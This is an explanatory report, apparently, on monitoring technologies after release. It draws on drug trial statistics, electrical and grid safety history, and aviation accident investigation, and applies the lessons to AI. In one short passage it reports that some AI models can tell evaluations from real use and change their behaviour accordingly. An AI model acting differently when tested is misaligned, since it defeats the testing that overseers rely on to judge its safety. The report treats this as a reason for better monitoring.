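# Monitoring technologies after release and responding to their failures, from electricity to advanced AI

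## Why testing before release is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic collection of information on how a technology behaves once people are using it. For example, drug regulators gather doctors' reports of side effects, and aviation authorities collect pilots' accounts of flights that nearly went wrong. Monitoring goes together with incident response, the steps a company or an authority takes to contain a known failure, notify the people affected, find the cause, correct it and prevent a repeat. Makers test most products before selling them, and the tests catch many problems, but they can miss serious harms, such as the severe birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide around 1960. Tests miss failures partly for statistical reasons and partly because of how people use products outside the laboratory.

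### What a trial without harm can rule out

Suppose that a new medicine harms each person who takes it with probability p, and that one person's luck has no bearing on another's. A given person escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n people in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a trial with no harm in it became a real surprise? Statisticians conventionally draw the line at a 5% chance:

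(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n people has an event, the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 3 in n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applied it to their own profession, surgery, where colleagues were claiming keyhole operations with no complications. They calculated the bound for published series of gallbladder and appendix operations, none of which included a vascular injury that caused the loss of a limb or death. The bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The approximation is good for n above 30, and at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact answer of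 14%.

For a trial of 3,000 people, the rule puts the bound at 1 in 1,000. A medicine that injures 1 person in 1,000 therefore has about a one-in-twenty chance of injuring no one in the trial. If 10 million people then take it, it will injure about 10,000 of them. The trial is much more likely to miss rarer harms.

| True frequency of the harm | Chance that 3,000 people show no case | Expected injuries among 10 million users |
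|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |

The 95% bound is an upper limit on the risk and a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who adopt the bound out of caution and use it in later calculations may make worse decisions as a result. A regulator who treated 1 in 1,000 as the best guess for every drug with a clean trial would reject many good drugs. The paper recommends using other evidence, such as the record of similar drugs, and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later calculations.

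The table also overstates a trial's ability to detect side effects, because it assumes that anyone who sees a case will recognise it as one. A single stroke among 3,000 elderly patients would look like chance. Researchers need a comparison group that did not take the drug to distinguish the strokes it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

Real trials often have fewer than 3,000 participants. European, Japanese and American regulators agreed on common expectations in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It covers drugs that people take over long periods for conditions that are not life-threatening. The regulators expected about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, and accepted 100 people treated for a full year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the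 yearly rate could still be as high as 3%. The guideline states that trials are "not expected to characterize rare adverse events", such as those that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines (for rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines. A side effect seen in none of these people could still affect as many as roughly 1 in 600, 1 in 110 and 1 in 3,300 recipients, respectively. The overall median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

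The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If its developer, the company that trains it, sends it a million test requests and sees no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion requests from the public would produce 3,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour of concern, which can be tiny without being zero. The largest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to larger-scale use, up to a thousand times larger in their experiments. This improves on the rule of three, but it requires testers to name the behaviour in advance and to use queries that resemble what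 the public will send.

### How ordinary use differs from a test

It is hard to make trial participants resemble the people who will later use a drug. Drug companies choose who enters a trial, and FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005) asks them to specify whom they studied little or not at all: children, the elderly, pregnant women, people with liver or kidney disease, and people whose illness is more or less severe than the participants'. After approval, the drug may soon reach all of these groups. Enrolling more of the same healthy adults would not have helped, because the rule of three holds only if participants are a fair sample of the drug's eventual users. WHO's *Tools and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance* describes trial data as "by design insufficient" for judging safety in routine care.

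Some AI models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence for such a model than for a drug, whose chemistry is the same in a trial and at home, and a larger test of the same kind does not fix this. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says the experts behind the report also concluded that evaluations often fail to anticipate how systems perform in the world.

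People also use products in ways their makers did not intend. They take medicines with alcohol, stand on swivel chairs to change light bulbs and plug heaters into cables meant for lamps. Makers foresee some of this, but they can foresee much less with a general-purpose technology, because buyers build new products out of it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies which adapt an AI model to their own purposes can unintentionally compromise its safety features. The original developer could not have tested the adapted version before release because it did not yet exist.

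Some harms also take years to develop, and a one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes four, however many people it enrols. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* traces medicines that companies or regulators took off the market. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of a harmful reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. These medians combine the time some harms took to develop with delays in detecting them and hesitation in acting on them.

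Safety problems found after a drug's release rarely lead to its withdrawal. Between 2011 and 2020 the FDA gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval, which lets promising drugs for serious illnesses reach patients on earlier evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* finds that the agency later took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. It added new warnings and precautions to the labels of 33 drugs, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. For medicines, monitoring mainly lets doctors keep prescribing a drug while knowing more about whom it might hurt.

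### The five tasks of a monitoring system

Any monitoring system has to detect, report, investigate, correct and learn from failures. Suppose an electric kettle's handle passes every factory test, but a year of steam softens the glue inside and some handles come off. A customer detects the failure when she scalds her hand and realises that the handle was at fault, not her grip. She reports it to the shop, the shop tells the manufacturer, and with luck somebody records the batch number. An engineer investigates by cutting open returned handles and finds that one supplier changed its glue in March. The manufacturer then takes corrective action, which means any change after release that reduces harm. It stops sales, writes to buyers and sends out new handles. Learning, the easiest task to skip, means that the manufacturer adds a steam-ageing test and that other firms using the same glue hear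 about the problem and check their own kettles.

The process fails if any step fails. Without the batch number, the engineer cannot tell which kettles are faulty. If the recall letters go to old addresses, buyers don't receive them and the handles keep coming off. Delay also matters, and it has two parts. Suppose the scald happens on 3 May, the manufacturer hears of it on 20 June and writes to buyers on 1 August. The detection lag, from the event to its discovery by the party responsible, is about seven weeks. The notification lag, from discovery to telling the people affected or the authorities, is another six. Better reporting channels shorten the detection lag, but the notification lag depends on the company, which may have reasons to wait.

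Companies and regulators have reasons to favour some explanations of a failure over others. A kettle manufacturer would rather blame its glue supplier, and the regulator that approved the kettle may not want to find that its approval was careless. Some industries therefore use an independent investigator, which establishes causes but does not regulate, operate or sell the technology. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) highlight the investigative boards in transport, whose findings on root causes inform new safety measures, and propose an equivalent for AI.

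### Incidents and near misses

The scald was an incident, an event in which a technology's use or malfunction causes harm. If the handle had come off over an empty sink, that would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The engineer learns the same thing about the glue from either. Collecting reports of near misses can reveal the fault before anybody gets hurt, but people seldom complain when they haven't been hurt, so somebody has to ask for these reports and make them easy to send.

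With AI, it can be hard to tell an incident from a near miss. Definitions vary across laws and databases, but Dixon and Frase broadly describe an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers tangible or intangible harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. One of their examples is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people seeking help. This was an incident if a user followed the advice and fell ill, but a near miss if every user ignored it. Because a person who eats badly after a conversation leaves no wreckage to examine, investigators may never find out which it was.

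### Waiting for reports and searching for problems

Passive surveillance means waiting for users, professionals or companies to report problems. It is cheap, covers every user, and can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. But the number of reports depends on much besides the harm itself. The FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* lists the time since a drug's launch, media attention and regulators' activity among the factors that affect it, and notes that the details in reports are often incomplete. Urging doctors to report increases the number of reports, but these have the same gaps.

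Analysts search the reports for a signal, which is a pattern that may indicate a new hazard and calls for investigation. They must decide how strong a pattern has to be before they act on it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards. At any threshold, the absence of a signal is weak evidence of safety, because a hazard that nobody reports produces no signal.

Active surveillance means searching usage records for problems without waiting for a report. The kettle manufacturer could go through its warranty returns every week and count the loose handles. The FDA uses the term more broadly, for any continuous, organised effort to count all the adverse events, including questionnaires to patients. These methods have drawbacks. Doctors fail to return the questionnaires, the hospitals that agree to take part may not be typical, and insurance records, which exist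 for billing, often lack the medical detail that researchers want. Patients may also object to strangers reading their files. A search also tends to miss problems that nobody thought to look for, which is a good reason to keep collecting the reports people send in.

### Counts and rates

Usage records are useful because they include the uses in which nothing went wrong. Exposure is the amount of use a technology gets, measured in flights, doses, miles or sessions, and dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. A count of incidents alone can rank products in the wrong order, as with these two invented kettles.

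| | Times boiled | Reported scalds | Scalds per million boils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 100 million | 200 | 2 |
| Kettle B | 5 million | 50 | 10 |

Kettle B is five times as dangerous per boil as Kettle A, but so few people own one that a newspaper printing the raw counts would make Kettle A look four times as dangerous.

Even the rates mislead if owners of one kettle report scalds more readily than owners of the other. Suppose owners tell the manufacturer about every scald from Kettle B, because it is new and in the news, but only one in twenty from Kettle A. Kettle A has then caused 4,000 scalds, or 40 per million boils, which makes it the more dangerous kettle again. A sound comparison requires the number of uses and a rough estimate of how many harms go unreported. Judging whether a kettle is badly made also requires the background rate, which is how often people scald themselves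 with well-made kettles.

A developer can count every session with an AI model that runs on its own servers, but outsiders mostly cannot. Gailmard and colleagues list this kind of information gap between companies and regulators among the main obstacles to regulating AI. Electrical engineers, airlines, drug regulators, carmakers and network operators all had to find ways to learn about failures that someone else saw first. Their history bears on what made each of their systems work and which of those conditions hold for AI.

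## Electricity: from fire insurers' inspections to automatic grid protection

In the 1880s fire insurers were well placed to notice that electric wiring caused fires, because they paid for the damage. Thomas Edison wrote to New York's insurers in May 1881 that his company's lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year there had been at least 23 electrical fires in New England, according to O'Reilly's textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. Later accounts trace the figure to one insurer, which counted 23 fires in 65 textile mills. A lamp manufacturer could not have worked out this rate, because it heard at most from its own customers.

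In October 1881 New York's insurers adopted a short list of wiring rules, "subject to future additions". The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* required wires to have 50% more conductivity than the number of lamps called for, two coats of insulation and non-conducting fastenings. The insurers could enforce the rules without a law by refusing to cover buildings that broke them.

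That threat mattered at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes miles of untried wiring near walls of jute and plaster, and insurers who considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. The fair's director strengthened the fire brigade and water supply and adopted stricter inspections. The insurers sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston insurers, and they insured the fair partly because of his inspections.

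Merrill had already urged his Boston employer to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the employer refused. In 1894, with backing from fire insurers and some manufacturers, he opened a testing bureau in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL; "underwriter" is another word for insurer). His first official report was on an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed only that it was fireproof. In 1895 his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

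Insurers had a better reason than manufacturers to pay for this work. They saved money on every fire it prevented, whoever made the wire, while a manufacturer could profit from safer wire only if buyers could tell it from cheap wire, and few buyers could.

### How fires changed the wiring rules

By 1895 American electricians faced five conflicting wiring codes. In March 1896, twenty-three people met in New York to agree on one, according to the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*. They came from General Electric, Westinghouse, the telegraph companies, the architects' and fire engineers' associations, and the insurers. Merrill attended for the insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters. The Board issued the *National Electrical Code* in 1897, so the rules for wiring buildings came from the insurers, who paid for fire damage. By 1899 the Board also had a list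 of approved fittings, so electricians could know in advance what inspectors would accept.

The engineers learned of failures in several ways. UL's 1911 template for test reports had a section for a device's "record in service", alongside the laboratory results. Inspectors visited factories, and engineers retested approved appliances at least once a year. UL's newsletter, which began in 1915, ran a column on electrical fires and accidents, including the death of a labourer whose iron bar struck 5,000-volt wires. The National Fire Protection Association, which worked with UL and the insurers on installation rules, built UL's findings into its codes. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, also revised its separate rules for people who work near live lines after many companies had used them for 15 months.

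This feedback relied more on engineers' judgement than on statistics. UL chose the cases in its newsletter "as illustrating conditions of special interest", so readers learned how accidents happened but not how often. The system also focused mostly on harms that insurers paid for. UL and other fire-prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where it saved lives by slowing fires. It later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it. Fire insurers hear about a fire within days, but lung disease may appear decades later and produces no fire claim.

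In 1917, UL separated financially from the insurers and began to rely on fees from manufacturers, which created a temptation to please them. But UL charged manufacturers whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed.

### Preparing the grid for the next failure

Wiring rules protect a building from its own faults, but not from a blackout caused by a line failing hundreds of kilometres away. By the 1960s utilities had connected their networks so that they could share power stations. On 9 November 1965 a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a dangerous current, switched off one of five lines that carried power from a station near Niagara towards Toronto. The power shifted to the other four lines, which switched off within about three seconds. The resulting surge blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, affecting about 30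 million people. The relay was working properly, but its setting was too low for the load the line had come to carry.

The industry responded in 1968 by founding what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards for running the grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the system relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

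Because utilities could not store electricity cheaply in bulk, their generators had to match demand from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. It should be 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Electrical engineers therefore have a continuous measure of the whole system's health, which few other industries have.

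Operators cannot tell from frequency which line is about to overload, so they also collect more detailed data. Instruments at power stations and substations send control rooms readings of voltage, power flow and switch position every few seconds or minutes. Software called a state estimator fits these readings to a mathematical model of the grid. Operators can then run a contingency analysis, which removes one line or generator at a time from the model and checks whether the rest would overload.

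They do this to comply with the N-1 criterion, under which the grid must keep running safely after the loss of any single element. After a failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could withstand another. A grid that is one fault away from a cascade breaks the rule even if every customer still has power. Operators therefore have to treat a near miss as an emergency, and they can find one by calculation without waiting for a report.

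### Why people cannot stop a falling frequency

Half an hour is long enough to start a spare generator or reroute power. But if a large power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power, and for the first moments the missing energy comes from the heavy spinning rotors of the remaining generators. This slows the rotors, which lowers the grid's frequency.

Engineers describe this reserve with an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the system's full capacity. Take a 50 Hz system with a capacity of 50 gigawatts (GW) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Its rotors store 4 × 50 = 200 gigawatt-seconds. If it loses 2 GW of generation, the rotors give up 2 gigawatt-seconds every second, or 1% of their energy. Because the energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed, a 1% loss of energy means a loss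 of speed of about 0.5%, and 0.5% of 50 Hz is 0.25 Hz. In general,

rate of frequency change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

and here

(2 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.25 Hz per second

In continental Europe, automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz. If the frequency kept falling at its initial rate, it would reach that level in four seconds. Solar panels and many wind turbines connect through electronics and normally add little inertia, so a system that relies on them more heavily may have even less time.

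| Inertia constant | Initial fall after losing 2 GW of 50 GW | Time to reach 49 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.17 Hz per second | 6 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.25 Hz per second | 4 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 0.50 Hz per second | 2 seconds |

In practice the fall in frequency slows, because generators with spare capacity detect it and automatically raise their output. If that isn't enough, automatic load shedding begins: relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers at preset levels. In the example, cutting off 2 GW of demand would restore the balance and stop the fall. Some neighbourhoods lose power so that the whole system does not collapse. An operator could not choose which neighbourhoods to disconnect in four seconds, so engineers choose in advance. Designers of automatic limits on AI systems would also have to make such choices in advance.

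### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours. The Task Force, which the American and Canadian governments set up the day after the blackout, reconstructed the afternoon's events almost minute by minute.

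At about 12:15 MISO's state estimator began to give unreliable results because its model showed a failed line as in service. An analyst corrected the model by about 13:00. While he worked, he had stopped the software from running automatically every five minutes, and he forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before he went to lunch. His colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed outside MISO's area and the model was wrong again. The software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04.

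FirstEnergy, meanwhile, lost a generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, at 13:31. It did not run a contingency analysis to see what another failure would do. At about 14:14 the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and by 14:54 both the main server and its backup had failed. None of the operators realised this for more than an hour, because they would also have seen no new alarms if the grid had been running normally. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the failure and were trying to repair it, but the company had no effective procedure for the two groups to update each other.

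At 15:05 a 345,000-volt line touched a tree and disconnected. The operators did not know this had happened, so they did not know that the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion or that the 30-minute limit had started. Within the next 40 minutes, two more major lines touched trees and disconnected, although neither was loaded above its normal rating. Smaller lines then overloaded and failed in turn. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and the failures spread beyond Ohio. By 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands.

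About 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the start of the wider cascade. That was enough time to relieve the remaining lines by disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but the operators lacked the information to see that they needed to. Once the cascade began, they had about six minutes, and much of the damage happened within seconds. FirstEnergy also lacked adequate equipment to shed load automatically when voltage fell in the Cleveland-Akron area. Better alarms could have helped during the first hour, but after that only automatic protection could have acted fast enough.

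Operators may also hesitate to black out paying customers based on a forecast. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) placed responsibility for the tree contacts with the people who were supposed to keep the lines clear: "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose".

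### From voluntary to mandatory standards

NERC identified seven violations of its standards by FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators, but had no power to penalise them. Companies that failed its audits had no obligation to fix the problems either. NERC also had no effective way to check whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from earlier blackouts, so the same failures could recur even after a thorough investigation.

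The Task Force attributed these weaknesses partly to NERC's lack of independence from the industry it oversaw. Peer pressure had also become less effective. Utilities that had once owned everything from the power station to the customer's meter had begun to split up and compete, which changed their incentives to follow shared rules. The Task Force considered the most important of its 46 recommendations to be that Congress should make the reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

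Penalties alone would not have been enough. NERC's standards had no specific requirements for cutting back trees and no detailed requirements for testing critical control-room software, so an inspector would have struggled to prove a breach. The Task Force claimed only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

After a second huge blackout, Congress used the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, subject to the commission's approval. The commission chose NERC in 2006. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, 39 years after NERC's founding, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Industry experts still wrote the rules, but the government could now approve them and back them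 with fines.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). European law required an expert panel to investigate, and its final report appeared on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months later.

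The blackout was new because it began with voltage that was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and suitably controlled generators can absorb it. But generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Any that were absorbing reactive power then stop doing so, which raises the voltage further and disconnects more generators.

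ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), shows how quickly this happened. At 12:32:57 Spain lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation around Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost 727 MW around Badajoz, and a second later another 928 MW across five provinces. These losses total about 2 gigawatts (GW), and continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, so a shortage of power alone should not have brought the system down. But the voltage kept rising and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the continent, and by 12:33:21 their alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

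Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had drawn on earlier blackouts to design it for a shortage of generation, so it was poorly suited to this blackout. Disconnecting customers makes up for missing power, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

The panel found no single root cause. Several weaknesses had left the voltage with too little control:

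- Spain allowed its main 400,000-volt network to reach 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect.
- Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed.
- Conventional power stations had to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and the rules attached no financial consequence to falling short.
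- Operators switched shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Some generators also had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. The rule on conventional power stations shows that the American reform of 2005 solved only part of a general problem, because a requirement can be mandatory and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

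The companies involved disagree about who was to blame. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the large utilities' association accused the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage and of operating the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Both sides have money at stake, and the panel's mandate did not include assigning liability.

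The blackout also added to a political argument over Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The panel's evidence mostly supports him, though the way wind and solar plants were set up contributed to the voltage problem. Technology to make such plants respond to voltage already existed, and in June 2025 Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, approved new rules that allow them to provide this service.

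The panel was only partly independent. Operators from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, led its 49 members, but Red Eléctrica and the CNMC also had seats. Their representatives knew the Spanish grid well, but they were helping to judge their own organisations. The panel still criticised Spain's voltage control, and El HuffPost's *Fin de la investigación europea del apagón* reports that it also criticised Red Eléctrica, the utilities, renewable plants and the national regulators.

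Missing data limited what the panel could establish. El HuffPost reports that the panel asked for the voltages at which some renewable plants had disconnected and never received them. The trade site Digital Substation says that the grid had too few synchronised measuring devices for investigators to fully reconstruct the power oscillations of the last few minutes. The American and Canadian Task Force had called for time-synchronised recorders in 2004.

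The panel made more than 20 recommendations, including faster voltage control, better-matched protection settings and automatic defences that can handle rapid changes in voltage. It also called for regular tests of black start, the procedure for restarting a dead grid using power stations that can start without outside electricity. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest, after some of the first black-start attempts failed.

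In October 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reported that the regulator, the CNMC, wanted Red Eléctrica to have more control over the power stations responsible for restoring supply. The CNMC also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. A full test would require deliberately blacking out the country, so operators have to test individual power stations and sections of the network and infer from the results how the whole grid would restart.

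## Aviation: independent investigation and confidential reporting

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout included the grid operator and the regulator whose conduct it had to judge. In early American aviation, investigators were even less independent. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Department of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft, ran the navigation beacons and investigated crashes. After an airliner crash in Missouri killed a senator in 1935, the department mainly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee put much of the blame on the department's own navigation aids.

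Congress took decades to separate accident investigation from regulation. In 1938 it created an Air Safety Board, but two years later a reorganisation gave the board's work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated the airlines. In 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations. It made its own decisions but depended on the new Department of Transportation for administrative support. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control. A 1974 law took the NTSB out of the department.

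The NTSB must establish the facts, circumstances and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, and of certain road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents, according to its chairwoman's Senate testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). It needs to be independent of the FAA because the FAA's decisions often contribute to crashes. An investigator who worked for the FAA would have to criticise his employer in those cases, and airlines would have good reason to doubt him if he found the FAA blameless.

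Most other countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the annex in 1951. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but in separate proceedings. A mechanic who expects his account to be used to convict him will probably say as little as possible, and the investigators may never learn why he fitted the wrong part. American law supports this separation by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual evidence.

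### How an investigation works

The NTSB invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties, because few people outside Boeing, for example, know a Boeing flight-control computer well enough to explain its failure. The parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. Parties send engineers and pilots, who work in groups under NTSB leaders, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They can submit their own analysis, but the board alone decides the probable cause. Annex 13 gives a similar role to the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based.

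A weakness of this arrangement is that a manufacturer that expects lawsuits supplies some of the people who examine its product. The NTSB accepts this because it would have less expertise without them. It limits the risk by including parties with rival interests, so that a pilots' union, for example, can object if a manufacturer blames the pilots too readily.

Flight recorders make investigators less dependent on what people choose to tell them. American regulators began requiring flight data recorders on large airliners in the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s. Early data recorders kept only a few measurements, while modern ones keep hundreds or more. Both kinds of recorder can survive a severe impact and fire, but they are no use if they have recorded over the relevant period. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, the crew landed safely,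 but the cockpit audio of the event was lost because the voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time. Congress responded that year by requiring 25-hour recorders.

The NTSB cannot order changes. It issues recommendations and tracks each one. FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974* lists A-75-45 (A for aviation, 75 for the year), which asked the FAA to move the monitor for a navigation aid into the control facility at Dulles airport, near Washington. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to a recommendation. The board then classes the response as acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the board gives up. According to the NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the board issued 131 new recommendations that year, 14 of them urgent. The public can see which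 recommendations an agency has refused, and this puts some pressure on the agency to act.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Boeing 727 operated by Trans World Airlines (TWA) was approaching Dulles in cloud. It was 44 nautical miles (81 km) from the airport when the controller told the crew they were "cleared" for an approach to runway 12. The captain took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet (about 550 metres). The controller expected them to follow the minimum altitudes on their chart, which were higher over the hills to the west. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

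The wreckage could not show why the crew had flown low enough to hit the mountain, so the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) relies on the flight recorders. The data recorder showed a steady descent to about 1,750 feet, with no sign of a fault in the aircraft. On the voice recorder, the captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on the chart, discussed it with the crew and decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. An alarm sounded seven seconds before impact, too late for them to recover.

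Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They had descended to 1,800 feet too early, but cleared the mountain and landed safely. They realised their mistake when they reviewed the chart afterwards.

United had started a programme that January which let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. The airline investigated and contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower. It understood from them that controllers would in future give this clearance nearer the airport, at about 30 nautical miles, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. Several other United pilots read the chart correctly, so the airline decided it did not need to make recommendations to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's pilots did not receive, warning that "cleared for the approach" generally put them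 on their own.

United had detected, reported and investigated the near miss well, but no channel existed for passing the lesson to other airlines. The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people withheld such reports because they feared punishment.

The FAA's later account of the crash, *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, suggests that wider distribution of United's findings might have prevented it. This is plausible because a TWA captain who had read United's notice would have had a reason to question his clearance. About half an hour before the crash, another airline's pilot did question a similar clearance, and the controller gave him a minimum altitude and a radar-guided approach. A reporting system could also have sent United's warning to the FAA, but it couldn't have made the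 agency act. The NTSB found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots might misunderstand the wording of such clearances. It listed the FAA's failure to act, despite knowing of the problem for several years, as a contributing factor.

After the crash, the FAA changed its procedures so that controllers gave altitude restrictions with these clearances. It also required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to rising ground. The FAA credits these systems and their successors with helping to cut the rate of crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground from one in 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

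### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975, but pilots were reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to act as a third party. NASA did aviation research but had no power to regulate or punish pilots. It also wanted the reports for its own studies of human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work under NASA on 15 April 1976, and the FAA helped pay for it.

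Anyone can send a report, on paper or online. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

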